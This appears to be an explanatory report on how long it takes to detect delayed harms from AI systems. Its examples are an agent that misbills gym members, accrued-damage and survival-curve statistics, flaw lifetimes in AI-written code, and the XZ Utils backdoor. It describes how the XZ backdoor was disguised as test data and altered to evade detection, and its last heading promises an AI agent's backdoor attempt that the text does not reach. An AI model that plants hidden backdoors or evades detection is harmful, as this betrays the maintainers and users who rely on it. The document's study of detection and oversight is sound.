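# How long it takes to detect AI harms that appear long after the action

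## What detection latency is and how delay turns into damage

Detection latency is the time between an AI system's action and when someone recognises that it has caused harm. For many failures this time is short. If a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price, for example, the customer may object and the shop will know the same day. Other actions look fine at first but cause harm weeks, months or years later. An attacker may find a flaw in AI-written code the following year, or the mental health of someone who talks to a chatbot every night may slowly worsen. Because people can't stop a harm they don't know about, the damage a failure does depends heavily on how long it goes undetected.

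Suppose a chain of gyms uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) to register new members. From 1 March, the agent puts ten new members a day on the wrong tariff. The first month of membership is free, so the mistake costs nobody anything until 31 March. After that, the billing system overcharges each of these members every day. One of them complains by email on 20 April and gets a standard reply. On 30 May, a bookkeeper compares the accounts with the price list and discovers the mistake.

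| Point on the timeline | In the example | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent enters the first wrong tariff | 0 |
| First harm | The billing system overcharges the first member | 30 |
| First recorded sign | A member complains by email | 50 |
| Recognition | The bookkeeper sees that wrong entries are costing members money | 90 |
| Attribution | The activity log shows that the agent made the entries | 94 |
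| Disclosure | The company writes to the members | 97 |
| Repair | Staff correct the entries | 100 |

The onset delay runs from the action to the first harm, here 30 days. The recognition delay runs from the first harm to recognition, here 60 days. Together they make up the detection latency of 90 days. Two more delays start at recognition. The disclosure delay (7 days) lasts until the organisation tells those affected, the authorities or the public, and the repair delay (10 days) lasts until someone stops or corrects the cause. The last three points on the timeline can come in a different order. A company may well repair a fault before it tells anyone, and sometimes attribution never happens.

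The recognition delay here consists of 20 days before the first recorded sign, when nothing was on file, and 40 days after it, when the evidence was on file but nobody put it together. Better record-keeping shortens only the first period. The delay also depends on which records people read. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which describes a method for finding AI harms in social media posts, points out that public databases of AI incidents depend on formal documentation or press reports, whereas a post is available as soon as the affected person chooses to post it.

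Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, divide the course of a slow disease in much the same way. For cancer, the induction period runs from exposure until cells turn malignant, and the latency period runs from then until the disease shows itself or a doctor finds it. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, a paper on mobile phones and cancer, adds that in practice researchers typically can't tell the two periods apart, so they report the sum. AI harms that develop gradually present the same difficulty. A shift in opinion, unlike an overcharge, has no specific date, so researchers can at best put bounds on the onset delay.

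Every case of this kind raises three questions: how long detection took or would take, what people needed to trace the harm to the AI system, and how much damage built up in the meantime.

### Why tests before release miss delayed harm

A developer who tests the gym's agent for a week before release sees no overcharging, whether the test covers ten memberships or ten million, because the test ends before the effect begins. Most tests of AI systems are far shorter than a week. *SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for describing evaluations of people working with AI, notes that many standard benchmarks run in seconds. Studies with human participants often last minutes or hours, and these are also prone to the novelty effect, in which people react to a new tool partly because it is new, so their early behaviour poorly predicts what they will do after a few months. Changes in habits and trust tend to appear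 only over days, months or years.

A tester who already suspected the tariff could set the billing system's clock forward by a month and see the overcharge at once. That works for software, but only for a fault that someone has thought to look for. Testers can't speed up effects on a person in the same way. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking an assistant whether some quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps confirming them. The paper offers this as an illustration, without evidence that it happens in any particular system. Even so, checking single answers, however many, cannot support a conclusion about sustained use.

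A longer test would still miss some harms, because they may appear only in settings that the test lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of language models that were further trained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. For psychological harm, much of what the test lacks is the user's own situation. In the Microsoft paper *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe that a long run of affectionate replies may do harm even if a single one does not, and that the outcome depends on personal circumstances missing from the developer's data.

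Monitoring after release works for some failures. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated systems that monitor an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and halt it or call in a human. The proposal gives most weight to high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as transferring money or deleting records. But this approach only works if the failure is recognizable when it happens. The gym's agent enters a valid tariff for a real member, so a monitor that checks for anomalies has nothing to flag.

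Akpinar and her co-authors count behaviour that might lead to harm instead of looking for the harm itself. They define eight such behaviours in a chatbot's replies, including claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships and promising to always agree with the user. In their best detector, a classifier that takes little compute screens the replies, and a language model judges the ones it flags. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the detector's detections agreed with a human annotator's labels, and it caught 76% of what the annotator had marked. A detector like this could raise an alarm during the onset delay, before there is any harm. But Akpinar and her co-authors chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and did not measure harm itself, so it is still unknown how much warning the alarm would give.

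Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Williams and Scurrell (2026) similarly complain in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers put off dealing with harms such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, because these "surface slowly and attribute poorly". They call medicines the closest precedent for monitoring such harms, since regulators require manufacturers to keep tracking a drug's long-term effects after approval. They cite a figure that 9% of AI medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

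### How damage accrues

Accrued damage is the harm that builds up between the first harm and the moment someone stops it. A small model shows how it depends on the delay. Let flawed actions occur at a steady rate of *r* a day from day 0. Each does nothing for *d* days, which is the onset delay, and after that does one unit of harm a day. Someone recognises the problem on day *L* and, to keep things simple, repairs everything the same day. An action taken on day *t* starts to do harm on day *t* + *d*, so by day *L* it has done *L* − *d* − *t* days of harm. Actions taken after day *L* − *d* have done none. Adding up over all the actions from day 0 to day *L* − *d* gives

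accrued harm-days = *r*(*L* − *d*)²/2

The square arises because the number of actions doing harm and the average time each has been doing it both grow with *L*. By day *L*, *r*(*L* − *d*) actions are doing harm, and each has been doing it for (*L* − *d*)/2 days on average.

In the gym example, *r* is 10, *d* is 30 and a harm-day is one member overcharged for one day. With recognition on day 90, the company has overcharged 600 members for an average of 30 days each, which makes 18,000 harm-days. If the bookkeeper had looked on day 60, the company would have overcharged 300 members for an average of 15 days each, or 4,500 harm-days. Cutting the latency by a third therefore removes three quarters of the damage. The onset delay is fixed, so the 30-day reduction halves the recognition delay, and the damage is proportional to the square of that delay.

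On day 90 there are also 300 members who joined in the last 30 days and are still in their free month. They have lost nothing yet, so they will not have complained, and someone has to search the registrations to find them. Their number is *rd*, whether recognition comes on day 60 or day 90.

These dormant cases make the repair delay more harmful than it looks. If staff need *R* days to correct the entries, and *R* is no longer than *d*, the total becomes *r*(*L* − *d* + *R*)²/2. Ten days of repair raise the damage from 18,000 harm-days to 24,500. Switching the agent off on day 90 does not reduce that figure, because the extra damage comes from entries the agent had already made. A wrong entry made on day 90 would not have cost anyone money before day 120.

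Real cases can differ from the model. The damage from a single flawed action, rather than a stream of them, is proportional to the recognition delay. If use of the system is growing, *r* grows too, and the damage rises faster than the square of the delay. Some harm continues after the repair, as when a thief has already copied the data. Latency also depends on the damage, because 600 overcharged members will send more complaints than 60, and someone is likely to notice sooner. Harms that affect few people, or affect each person only slightly, can therefore go on longest.

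### Why the harms already found understate the delay

Averaging the delays of harms already found underestimates how long detection usually takes, because no delay observed so far can be longer than the time since the system was deployed. Suppose people find half of a system's flaws two months after release and the other half after fourteen months. The true average is eight months, but a year after release, the average for the flaws found so far is only two.

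Statisticians call it censoring when observation ends before the event happens, as with a flaw that nobody has found yet. Epidemic researchers have studied the problem at length, because doctors need to know how long an illness lasts while most patients are still ill. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives an example from COVID-19. Among people who had died by 5 April 2020, those whose symptoms began on 20 March must have died in less than 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March in less than 5. The second group would appear to have died faster even if the disease was the same. Similarly, among harms found so far, those from the newest AI systems will always seem to have been found fastest, so a falling average delay is weak evidence that detection has improved.

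Growth makes the error worse. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* that while an epidemic is spreading, recent infections make up an outsized share of the data and can contribute only short delays. AI use has been growing in the same way.

The standard remedy is a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still unfound at each age. It includes flaws that have not been found, for as long as they were observed. For example, researchers might locate 100 flaws themselves and watch whether the software's maintainers also find them. All 100 are at least three months old, and the maintainers found 20 before they reached that age, which leaves 80% unfound. Forty of the remaining 80 are only just three months old, so observation of them stops there. The other 40 are at least six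 months old, and the maintainers found 10 of them between three and six months, so 75% of this group remained unfound. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives 60%, the estimated share of flaws still unfound at six months.

The average delay for the 30 flaws found is about two and a half months, assuming they were found at an even rate within each period. The curve, calculated with the Kaplan–Meier method, puts the median delay at more than six months, but how much more can't be determined from the data. The method also assumes that newer flaws will behave like older ones, which is doubtful if newer AI systems make subtler mistakes.

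Researchers are often in a weaker position than this, because a flaw enters their data only when someone finds it, and they don't know how many others there are. This is called truncation. Charniga and colleagues point out that dropping the unfound cases from a data set has the same effect. Corrections exist, but the one they recommend did poorly in simulated epidemics that combined very rapid growth with long delays, and slow harms from a fast-spreading technology have both features.

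### Attribution across a population and in one case

Recognition may require only a well-founded suspicion. Attribution requires showing that the AI system caused the harm, either across a population or in a single case. Courts have long had to distinguish population-level and individual causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, distinguishes general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused the disease in a particular person). The guide says that epidemiology addresses the general question.

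Some individual cases contain all the evidence needed to identify the cause. *INFERENCE*, a paper on causation in legal medicine, contrasts a man with a knife wound through the heart, whose death can be explained without statistics, with a lifelong smoker who dies of lung cancer. The smoker's case alone would not show that smoking was the cause. That inference depends on population studies in which smokers develop the disease at 25 times the rate of non-smokers.

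AI harms fall on both sides of this line. The gym's overcharges resemble the knife wound if the company kept a provenance record, which is stored evidence of which system did what and when. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists tamper-evident logs among the basic parts of an AI agent for this reason. The company used its log to find out in four days who had made the wrong entries. Otherwise it might never have learned whether the agent or an employee had made them, even though it knew they were wrong. But a provenance record shows only who acted, not whether the action caused the harm. Anyone can inspect how a wrong tariff leads to an overcharge, but even a complete transcript of someone's conversations with a chatbot doesn't show how that person would have fared without them.

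Detecting harms of that sort requires evidence from a population and a baseline rate, which is how often the same harm would occur without the AI system. Researchers estimate the baseline from a comparison group of similar people who did not use the system, but such a group is hard to find. Li and colleagues point out that if heavy users of an assistant become more isolated, the assistant may be causing the isolation, lonely people may be turning to the assistant, or both. Raw counts of incidents do not help much either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an example about conversational AI and self-harm in which the estimated number of incidents rises from one period to the next, but use rises faster, so the harm per use falls.

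Detecting a small effect on a common harm also requires data on many people. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people would suffer some harm in a year anyway, and 12 in 1,000 users of an AI system suffer it. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone will produce a gap of two or more in most comparisons. With a million in each group, the gap is 2,000, far more than chance could plausibly produce. Reaching such numbers takes time, which lengthens the recognition delay.

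Even then, the cause of any single case remains uncertain. Of the 12 users harmed, 2 are in excess of the baseline, so the simplest estimate is a one-in-six chance that the system caused a given user's harm. The same calculation gives 24 in 25 for the smoker. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* warns against treating this excess share as the probability of causation, because courts also count a cause that only made the event happen sooner. A system that hastened a breakdown that was coming anyway would have contributed to the harm, but would add little to the long-run count. The true chance for any one of the 12 could therefore be well above one in six, and the rates alone cannot show by how much.

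## Security flaws and bugs in code written by AI agents

Programmers keep the history of a program in a version-control system, usually Git. Each recorded change, or commit, has a date, an author and a message, and Git can show which commit last changed any line. A pull request is a proposed set of commits that the project's maintainers may merge into the program or reject. When an AI agent signs the commits it writes, this history also serves as a provenance record, without anyone having to set one up.

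An ordinary bug does harm as soon as someone runs the faulty code, which may be the same day it is written. A security flaw, or vulnerability, does no harm until an attacker uses it, and attackers never use most flaws. Its onset delay can last for years, and people often find the flaw before it hurts anyone. Researchers therefore tend to measure a flaw's lifetime, from the commit that introduced it to its discovery or repair, whether or not any harm followed.

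### How long defects stay in AI-written code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked defects in 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The commits came from 6,299 public GitHub repositories, each of which holds one project's code and history. The researchers counted a commit as AI-authored only if its metadata named the tool, for instance through a bot's email address. They used static analysers, which look for faulty patterns in code without running it, to check the changed files immediately before and after each commit. If a warning appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed, they counted the issue as introduced by the AI.

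The researchers found 484,366 such issues. About 89% were code smells, meaning code that works but is hard to maintain, such as an unused variable. Another 6% were correctness issues, and 4.7%, or 22,687, were security issues, which include risky habits as well as flaws an attacker could exploit immediately. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the warnings were real. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

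Liu and colleagues then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Still present | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
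| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

These figures are little help in estimating how long defects take to detect. A scanner found every issue, and could have done so on the day of the commit. The study measured something closer to a repair delay, the time people took to remove an issue that anyone who looked could have seen, but it doesn't record whether the maintainers had looked. The data also leave out defects that a scanner can't recognise, such as a permission rule that is written correctly but lets in the wrong people.

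The age groups don't form a survival curve either, because such a curve can never rise, and here the share rises from 21.3% to 28.2% before it drops. Each row contains different issues from different months, and the researchers checked each issue once. Still, the top row suggests that most of the issues that disappear do so within three months. Some of those issues may not have been repaired, since an issue also counted as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their survival rates may be slightly too low for this reason. They also had no comparison group, because programmers often use AI without leaving a trace in Git and the researchers didn't trust any set of supposedly human commits. We therefore don't know whether 22.7% is better or worse than the figure for code people write by themselves.

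The reported cases vary widely in severity and in how long the flaw lasted. In Stirling-PDF, a tool for editing PDF files, a maintainer removed an unused variable the day after Claude added it. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin wrote a function that passed on a variable called "cache" without defining it, so the function would fail whenever a program reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. A similar mistake by Copilot in Intel's librealsense lasted three weeks. Copilot also wrote a database query in Microsoft's data-formulator that might have let an attacker insert commands, and the query stayed in the code for several weeks. These periods can't be divided into onset, recognition and repair, because Git records when a line changed, not when somebody first ran into the error.

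There is a comparison with human code for a looser measure, which is how soon anyone changes a line again. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. Slightly more than half of the pull requests came from AI agents. The researchers watched each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, and treated the untouched lines as censored. Their main result is a hazard ratio of 0.83. The hazard is the rate at which lines that are still untouched get changed, and at 0.83 this rate was 17% lower for agent code than for human code in the same project. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. (News reports on the version of January 2026 give figures that the current version has replaced.)

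The difference is not firmly established. The ratio of 0.83 comes from weighting every pull request equally. When every line counts equally, a few very large pull requests dominate, the ratio moves to 0.91, and the difference could be due to chance. That difference also comes from Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, while Devin's code fared about the same as human code over the whole period. There was no difference in the first two weeks. Rahman and colleagues conclude only that agent code is not disposable, since no version of their analysis found that people had to change it sooner overall.

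Code that nobody changes may still contain an undiscovered defect. To check for this, Rahman and colleagues sorted later commits by the purpose stated in their messages. If agent code survived only because its defects took longer to surface, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. The shares were close, at 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code. This is some evidence that agent code doesn't hide more bugs of the kind that surface quickly, but the researchers followed some lines for only five months, and a flaw that takes years to find would not have appeared in either group. Their paper also cites conflicting work, including a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which a fix followed within 30 days for 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones.

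### Tracing a flaw to the commit that introduced it

Showing that an AI system wrote a particular flaw means working backwards from the day the flaw became public. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker that does this for security flaws in open-source software. Its name comes from vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want in ordinary language and leave most of the writing to an AI. The Vibe Security Radar traces each flaw in five steps:

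1. The lab's software collects advisories, the public notices that announce a flaw. Many have a CVE number, an identifier from the main international catalogue of vulnerabilities.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed the flaw, using the links in the advisory or a search of GitHub.
3. It takes the code that the fix changed and runs "git blame", a command that lists the commit that last altered each line. This gives one or more commits that may have introduced the flaw.
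4. It checks those commits for the signature of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. The list covers 40 tools.
5. A language model reads the fix to establish what the flaw was, then judges whether the signed commit actually caused it.

The causal check is necessary because "git blame" finds the last commit to touch a line, which may only have tidied it. It also matters which commit carries the AI signature. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found 448 advisories that linked to a commit with a direct AI attribution, but these commits were associated with the fix, so the signature shows that an AI helped with the repair. Segal and colleagues also discarded 29 of their 498 original matches because a person's name matched a tool's.

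Even when the commit that introduced a bug carries an agent's signature, the agent may not have written the faulty line. Rahman and colleagues audited a sample of the agent pull requests in their data and found that the agent had made substantive changes in 87% of them. In most of the others, a human had written the code or the history was unclear.

The latest public count lists 78 AI-linked flaws from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them rated critical or high. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article written after mid-July, still gave the same total and end date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March, so the count was rising fast when it ended. AI tools were writing more code, and people were publishing far more advisories of every kind,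 so the rise doesn't show that the tools had started to write worse code. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories on GitHub from January to late September 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years.

The 78 cases are a lower bound, and the true number is probably much higher. The lab scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of them had a fix to trace, so it could not trace the rest. Many of the remaining commits carry no signature even if an AI wrote them. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, while Claude Code always signs its commits, which is largely why it tops the list. People also remove signatures. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent written largely with AI, had more than 300 advisories, but its developers had removed most of the traces and Zhao's team could confirm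 only about 20. Zhao estimates from projects like this that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700, but this extrapolation depends on how typical OpenClaw is.

The count also leaves out closed-source software, flaws that never got an identifier and, above all, flaws that nobody has found. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly accessible vibe-coded applications and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, an average of about six each. Some entries on the Radar may not belong there, since "git blame" can pick the wrong commit and the language model can misjudge a borderline case, but these errors are unlikely to offset so many omissions.

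The count also does not show whether AI raises the rate of flaws. According to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao warned against calculating a ratio between the 74 cases confirmed at the time and the roughly 50,000 others. The lab had not detected AI in those others, but this did not show that humans wrote them.

Other researchers have compared how often AI and human code introduces bugs by tracing ordinary bug fixes back to the commits before them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as human ones, or slightly less often. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last commit to a file before a human bug fix. Claude Code made those commits only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. Both results include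 only bugs that someone has found and fixed. If the AI-written code is newer than the human code, as it usually is, a smaller share of its bugs will have been found, and it will seem less buggy than it is.

A scanner avoids that bias because it can flag a bug before anyone discovers it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found 0.47 new security warnings per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, where the AI wrote nearly everything, 0.15 where a person and an agent wrote the code together, and 0.12 in human-only commits. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no class of vulnerability that was more common in agents' pull requests than in human ones, and passwords written directly into the code were less common, at 0.9% against 2.2%. The two studies may be compatible, because pull requests are submitted for somebody to review, and in *SWE-chat* the rate was close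 to the human one when a person shared the work.

### How long flaws go unfound

Nobody appears to have published how long flaws in AI-written code last between introduction and disclosure. The tracing method provides both dates, since it identifies the commit that introduced the flaw and the advisory that disclosed it, but the Radar's public pages don't give the intervals.

One Radar entry allows a rough estimate of the time from release to disclosure. An AI-linked flaw in OpenClaw, which numbers its releases by date, let unauthorised users give the agent commands. It affected only the releases of 22 and 23 February 2026 and was on the Radar's list by 24 March, so it became public within about a month of reaching users. This case can't be treated as typical, because Liu and colleagues' data show AI commits becoming common only from mid-2025. Hardly any AI-written flaw disclosed by March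 2026 could therefore have been much more than a year old. Intervals calculated from the Radar would be too short for the same reason as those for early COVID-19 deaths, because the slow cases had not had time to enter the data.

Human-written code is the best available guide to how long flaws in agents' code go undetected. Four sources give lifetimes of accidental flaws (someone who plants a flaw on purpose also tries to hide it). *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by GitHub, estimated how long flaws in open-source projects go undetected before disclosure. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) measured the time from the version that introduced a flaw to the version that patched it in three cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla NSS. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) compared collections of ready-made packages for different programming languages. *Unveiling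 Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an average for JavaScript projects from a 2021 study by Bandara and colleagues.

| Source | Code | Lifetime of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, citing Bandara and colleagues | Open-source JavaScript projects | 511 days (average) |
| *Open Source, Open Threats?* | Packages, by language | 847 days for Rust to 1,473 for Ruby (averages) |
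| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Open-source projects on GitHub | 218 weeks, or about 1,526 days ("typically") |
| *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* | Three cryptographic libraries | 1,527 days (median) |

The figures in the last two rows are nearly identical by coincidence, since the methods differ. GitHub warns that its estimate is probably too high. Advisories often describe a flaw as affecting every version up to a certain number, and GitHub counted all of those versions as vulnerable even if the flaw was introduced in a later one. The figure for the cryptographic libraries errs on the low side, because it includes only flaws that someone has found. It also includes the time taken to release a patch, but that probably adds little, since GitHub put the typical time from disclosure to a fix at 4.4 weeks, compared with four years undetected.

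*Open Source, Open Threats?* reports that the average lifespan of flaws across all the package collections rose from 1,056 to 1,956 days in recent years. This could have happened without detection getting worse, because only old code can contain old flaws. For the same reason, the recorded lifespans of flaws in AI-written code are bound to lengthen over the next few years, even if people get no slower at finding them.

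If AI-written flaws last as long as those in the cryptographic libraries, half of the flaws that agents introduced in mid-2025 will still be there in late summer 2029. People may well find them sooner, because many follow familiar patterns and the tools for finding flaws have improved greatly since these baselines were collected.

### AI bug-finding and the repair backlog

In 2026 AI systems began to find very large numbers of security flaws, mostly in code that people had written years before. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) examined the CVE catalogue up to the end of October and found 2.3 times as many records as in 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% to 56%.

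It is as hard to tell whether AI found a flaw as whether AI wrote it. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder. Researchers who use AI don't have to credit it, so the true share is probably much higher, but the catalogue alone can't establish that AI caused the surge. The ages of the flaws are stronger evidence. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, severe bugs at least ten years old were being found 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Some of the newly found flaws were in code that experts and automated testing tools had checked for years. Outside firms checked 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners, and confirmed 90.6% of them.

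Each of these discoveries ends a delay that would otherwise have continued, but better detection of old flaws can make delays look longer in the statistics. A flaw found after twelve years is recorded as having a twelve-year lifetime, which can raise the average for 2026.

Repairs have not sped up to match the rise in reported flaws. Lbath and colleagues studied advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to software makers, and found that the median time from report to fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. With more than twice as many flaws arriving, an unchanged delay means more than twice as many are waiting for a fix at any moment. If the median covers only finished repairs, it may also be slow to reflect a backlog, because it leaves out reports still waiting for a fix.

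A count of fixed and unfixed flaws can't show how bad the backlog is without the date of each report. Suppose an AI developer has reported 5,000 flaws to maintainers, who have fixed 200 of them, or 4%. That share would be normal if most of the reports were a few weeks old, but it would point to serious delays if most had been waiting for half a year.

Part of the delay comes from checking whether a report is true. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind *Debt Behind the AI Boom*) examines 120,918 bug reports. It describes how the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026, after the share of reports they could confirm had dropped below 5%. By April the share had recovered to around 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high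 quality". Better reports waste less time, but maintainers still have to understand and repair each real flaw. Across the 101 projects in the study, maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers, the instructions or test code meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5.1% of the others.

AI may relieve the shortage it has caused. Lbath and colleagues conclude that, by October 2025, agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help. In an OpenAI repair pipeline for selected partners, only 0.53% of the fixes had to be withdrawn. But few organisations publish how many AI-written patches prove sound, and outside maintainers also have to check the patches they receive.

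The disclosure delay, by contrast, had already become much shorter before the surge. For packages that run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, *X.js* (2026) measured the gap between the release of a patch and the publication of the advisory that alerts users to the flaw. The median was 162 days for flaws up to 2018 and 64 days in 2021, and since 2023 it has been between one and five days. The old gap was dangerous because patches are public, so an attacker could read one and work out the flaw months before most users heard that they needed to update.

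Users then have to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues note from earlier research that companies can take more than six months to patch a piece of client software on 90% of their machines. For users of the remaining machines, the repair delay continues long after the maintainer has closed the case.

### What the flaws cost

Most flaws cause no known damage. If attackers exploit one flaw in a hundred, a rate assumed only to show the scale, that would be about one of the 78 confirmed flaws on the Vibe Security Radar, or four to seven if Zhao's estimate of 400 to 700 is right. Attackers prefer widely used software, and many vibe-coded projects have few users, which would lower the number. More than half of the confirmed flaws are rated critical or high, which might raise it. Zhao said in a Georgia Tech press release that the vulnerabilities lead to breaches, but the Radar lists severity ratings,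 not break-ins, so the actual damage from flaws in AI-written code remains uncounted.

Any measured rate of exploitation is likely to be too low, because it includes only the attacks that somebody noticed, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Attackers may also have been using a flaw long before it entered any catalogue. Lbath and colleagues cite an older measurement in which attackers had exploited publicly unknown flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Harm was building up during that time, and the software's makers had no reason to issue a fix. The amount of harm depends mostly on where the flaw is. A flaw in a little-used app exposes that app's users, while one in a common library exposes every program that contains the library at once.

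If attackers keep exploiting the same share of flaws, doubling the number of flaws will double the number exploited. Some of those attacks might never happen if the flaws stayed unknown. Lbath and colleagues quote one estimate that other people independently find only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws in a year. If that rate still held, publishing thousands of old flaws faster than anyone can repair them might do more harm than leaving them alone for a while.

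The estimate probably no longer holds, because it dates from a time when finding a flaw took scarce human skill. Lbath and colleagues judge that by October 2026 even open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could find and confirm flaws about as reliably as an expert. An attacker can now use the same tools to find a flaw that a maintainer leaves alone. So far the public records show no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to the first attack, but they can't show how many undisclosed flaws attackers have already found.

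## Backdoors planted in code: XZ Utils and a 2026 attempt by an AI agent

A backdoor is a hidden way into a program, put there on purpose. The idea is at least fifty years old. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes a US Air Force review of the Multics operating system that began in 1972. The reviewers raised the possibility of adding a "trap door" to an innocent system function. The function would behave normally except on one specific, very unlikely input, which would let whoever supplied it read or change any part of the system's core memory.

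If an ordinary bug makes a program fail on one input in a million, its users will soon find out. If a backdoor responds only to a secret 64-bit number, someone trying a million random numbers a second would need more than half a million years, on average, to trigger it by chance. The author of a backdoor also knows which checks the code has to pass and can test the backdoor against them before submitting it.

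Whoever plants a backdoor also decides when the harm starts, so the onset delay can be as long as they like, and the first harm may be the worst. The four years or so that accidental flaws lasted in cryptographic libraries are therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last, and it could easily last longer. But a backdoor has to run extra code inside the program, which can produce side effects, and a change elsewhere in the software can disable it before it is used. Both happened to the best-documented backdoor so far.

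### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A person or group, not an AI system, spent more than two years gaining the access needed to plant a backdoor in it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public emails and commits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Someone using the name Jia Tan sends the project a first, harmless patch |
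| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes to the code directly, which only a maintainer can do |
| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor |
| 4 March 2024 | Red Hat's Linux systems start to show memory errors at the backdoor's entry point |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, with an altered backdoor |
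| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovers the backdoor and reports it privately |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund announces it publicly |

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby and had little time for it. From April 2022, people complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged him to bring in a new maintainer. Most of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. Meanwhile, Jia Tan kept sending useful patches that look fine even in retrospect, so a reviewer who checked them all in 2022 would have found nothing wrong.

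The backdoor affected SSH, the usual way to control a server remotely, on Linux systems where SSH indirectly loads the XZ code. It let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in. The attacker had disguised most of the malicious code as test data, which reviewers had no reason to read closely.

Freund (2024) found the backdoor because it slowed down SSH logins. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* reports that logins on a development version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, were using a lot of processor time. With the backdoor installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, because the hidden code was searching memory for the functions it was written to replace. Freund, who noted that he was not a security researcher, at first suspected Debian's own package.

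The detection latency was 33 days from the backdoored release. Evidence was on file for the last 24 of those days, since the memory errors had appeared on 4 March. Jia Tan responded with a supposed fix and then changed the backdoor so that the errors would stop. Jia Tan was the person best placed to explain the errors but was working to hide their cause, whereas the author of an accidental bug usually helps to track it down.

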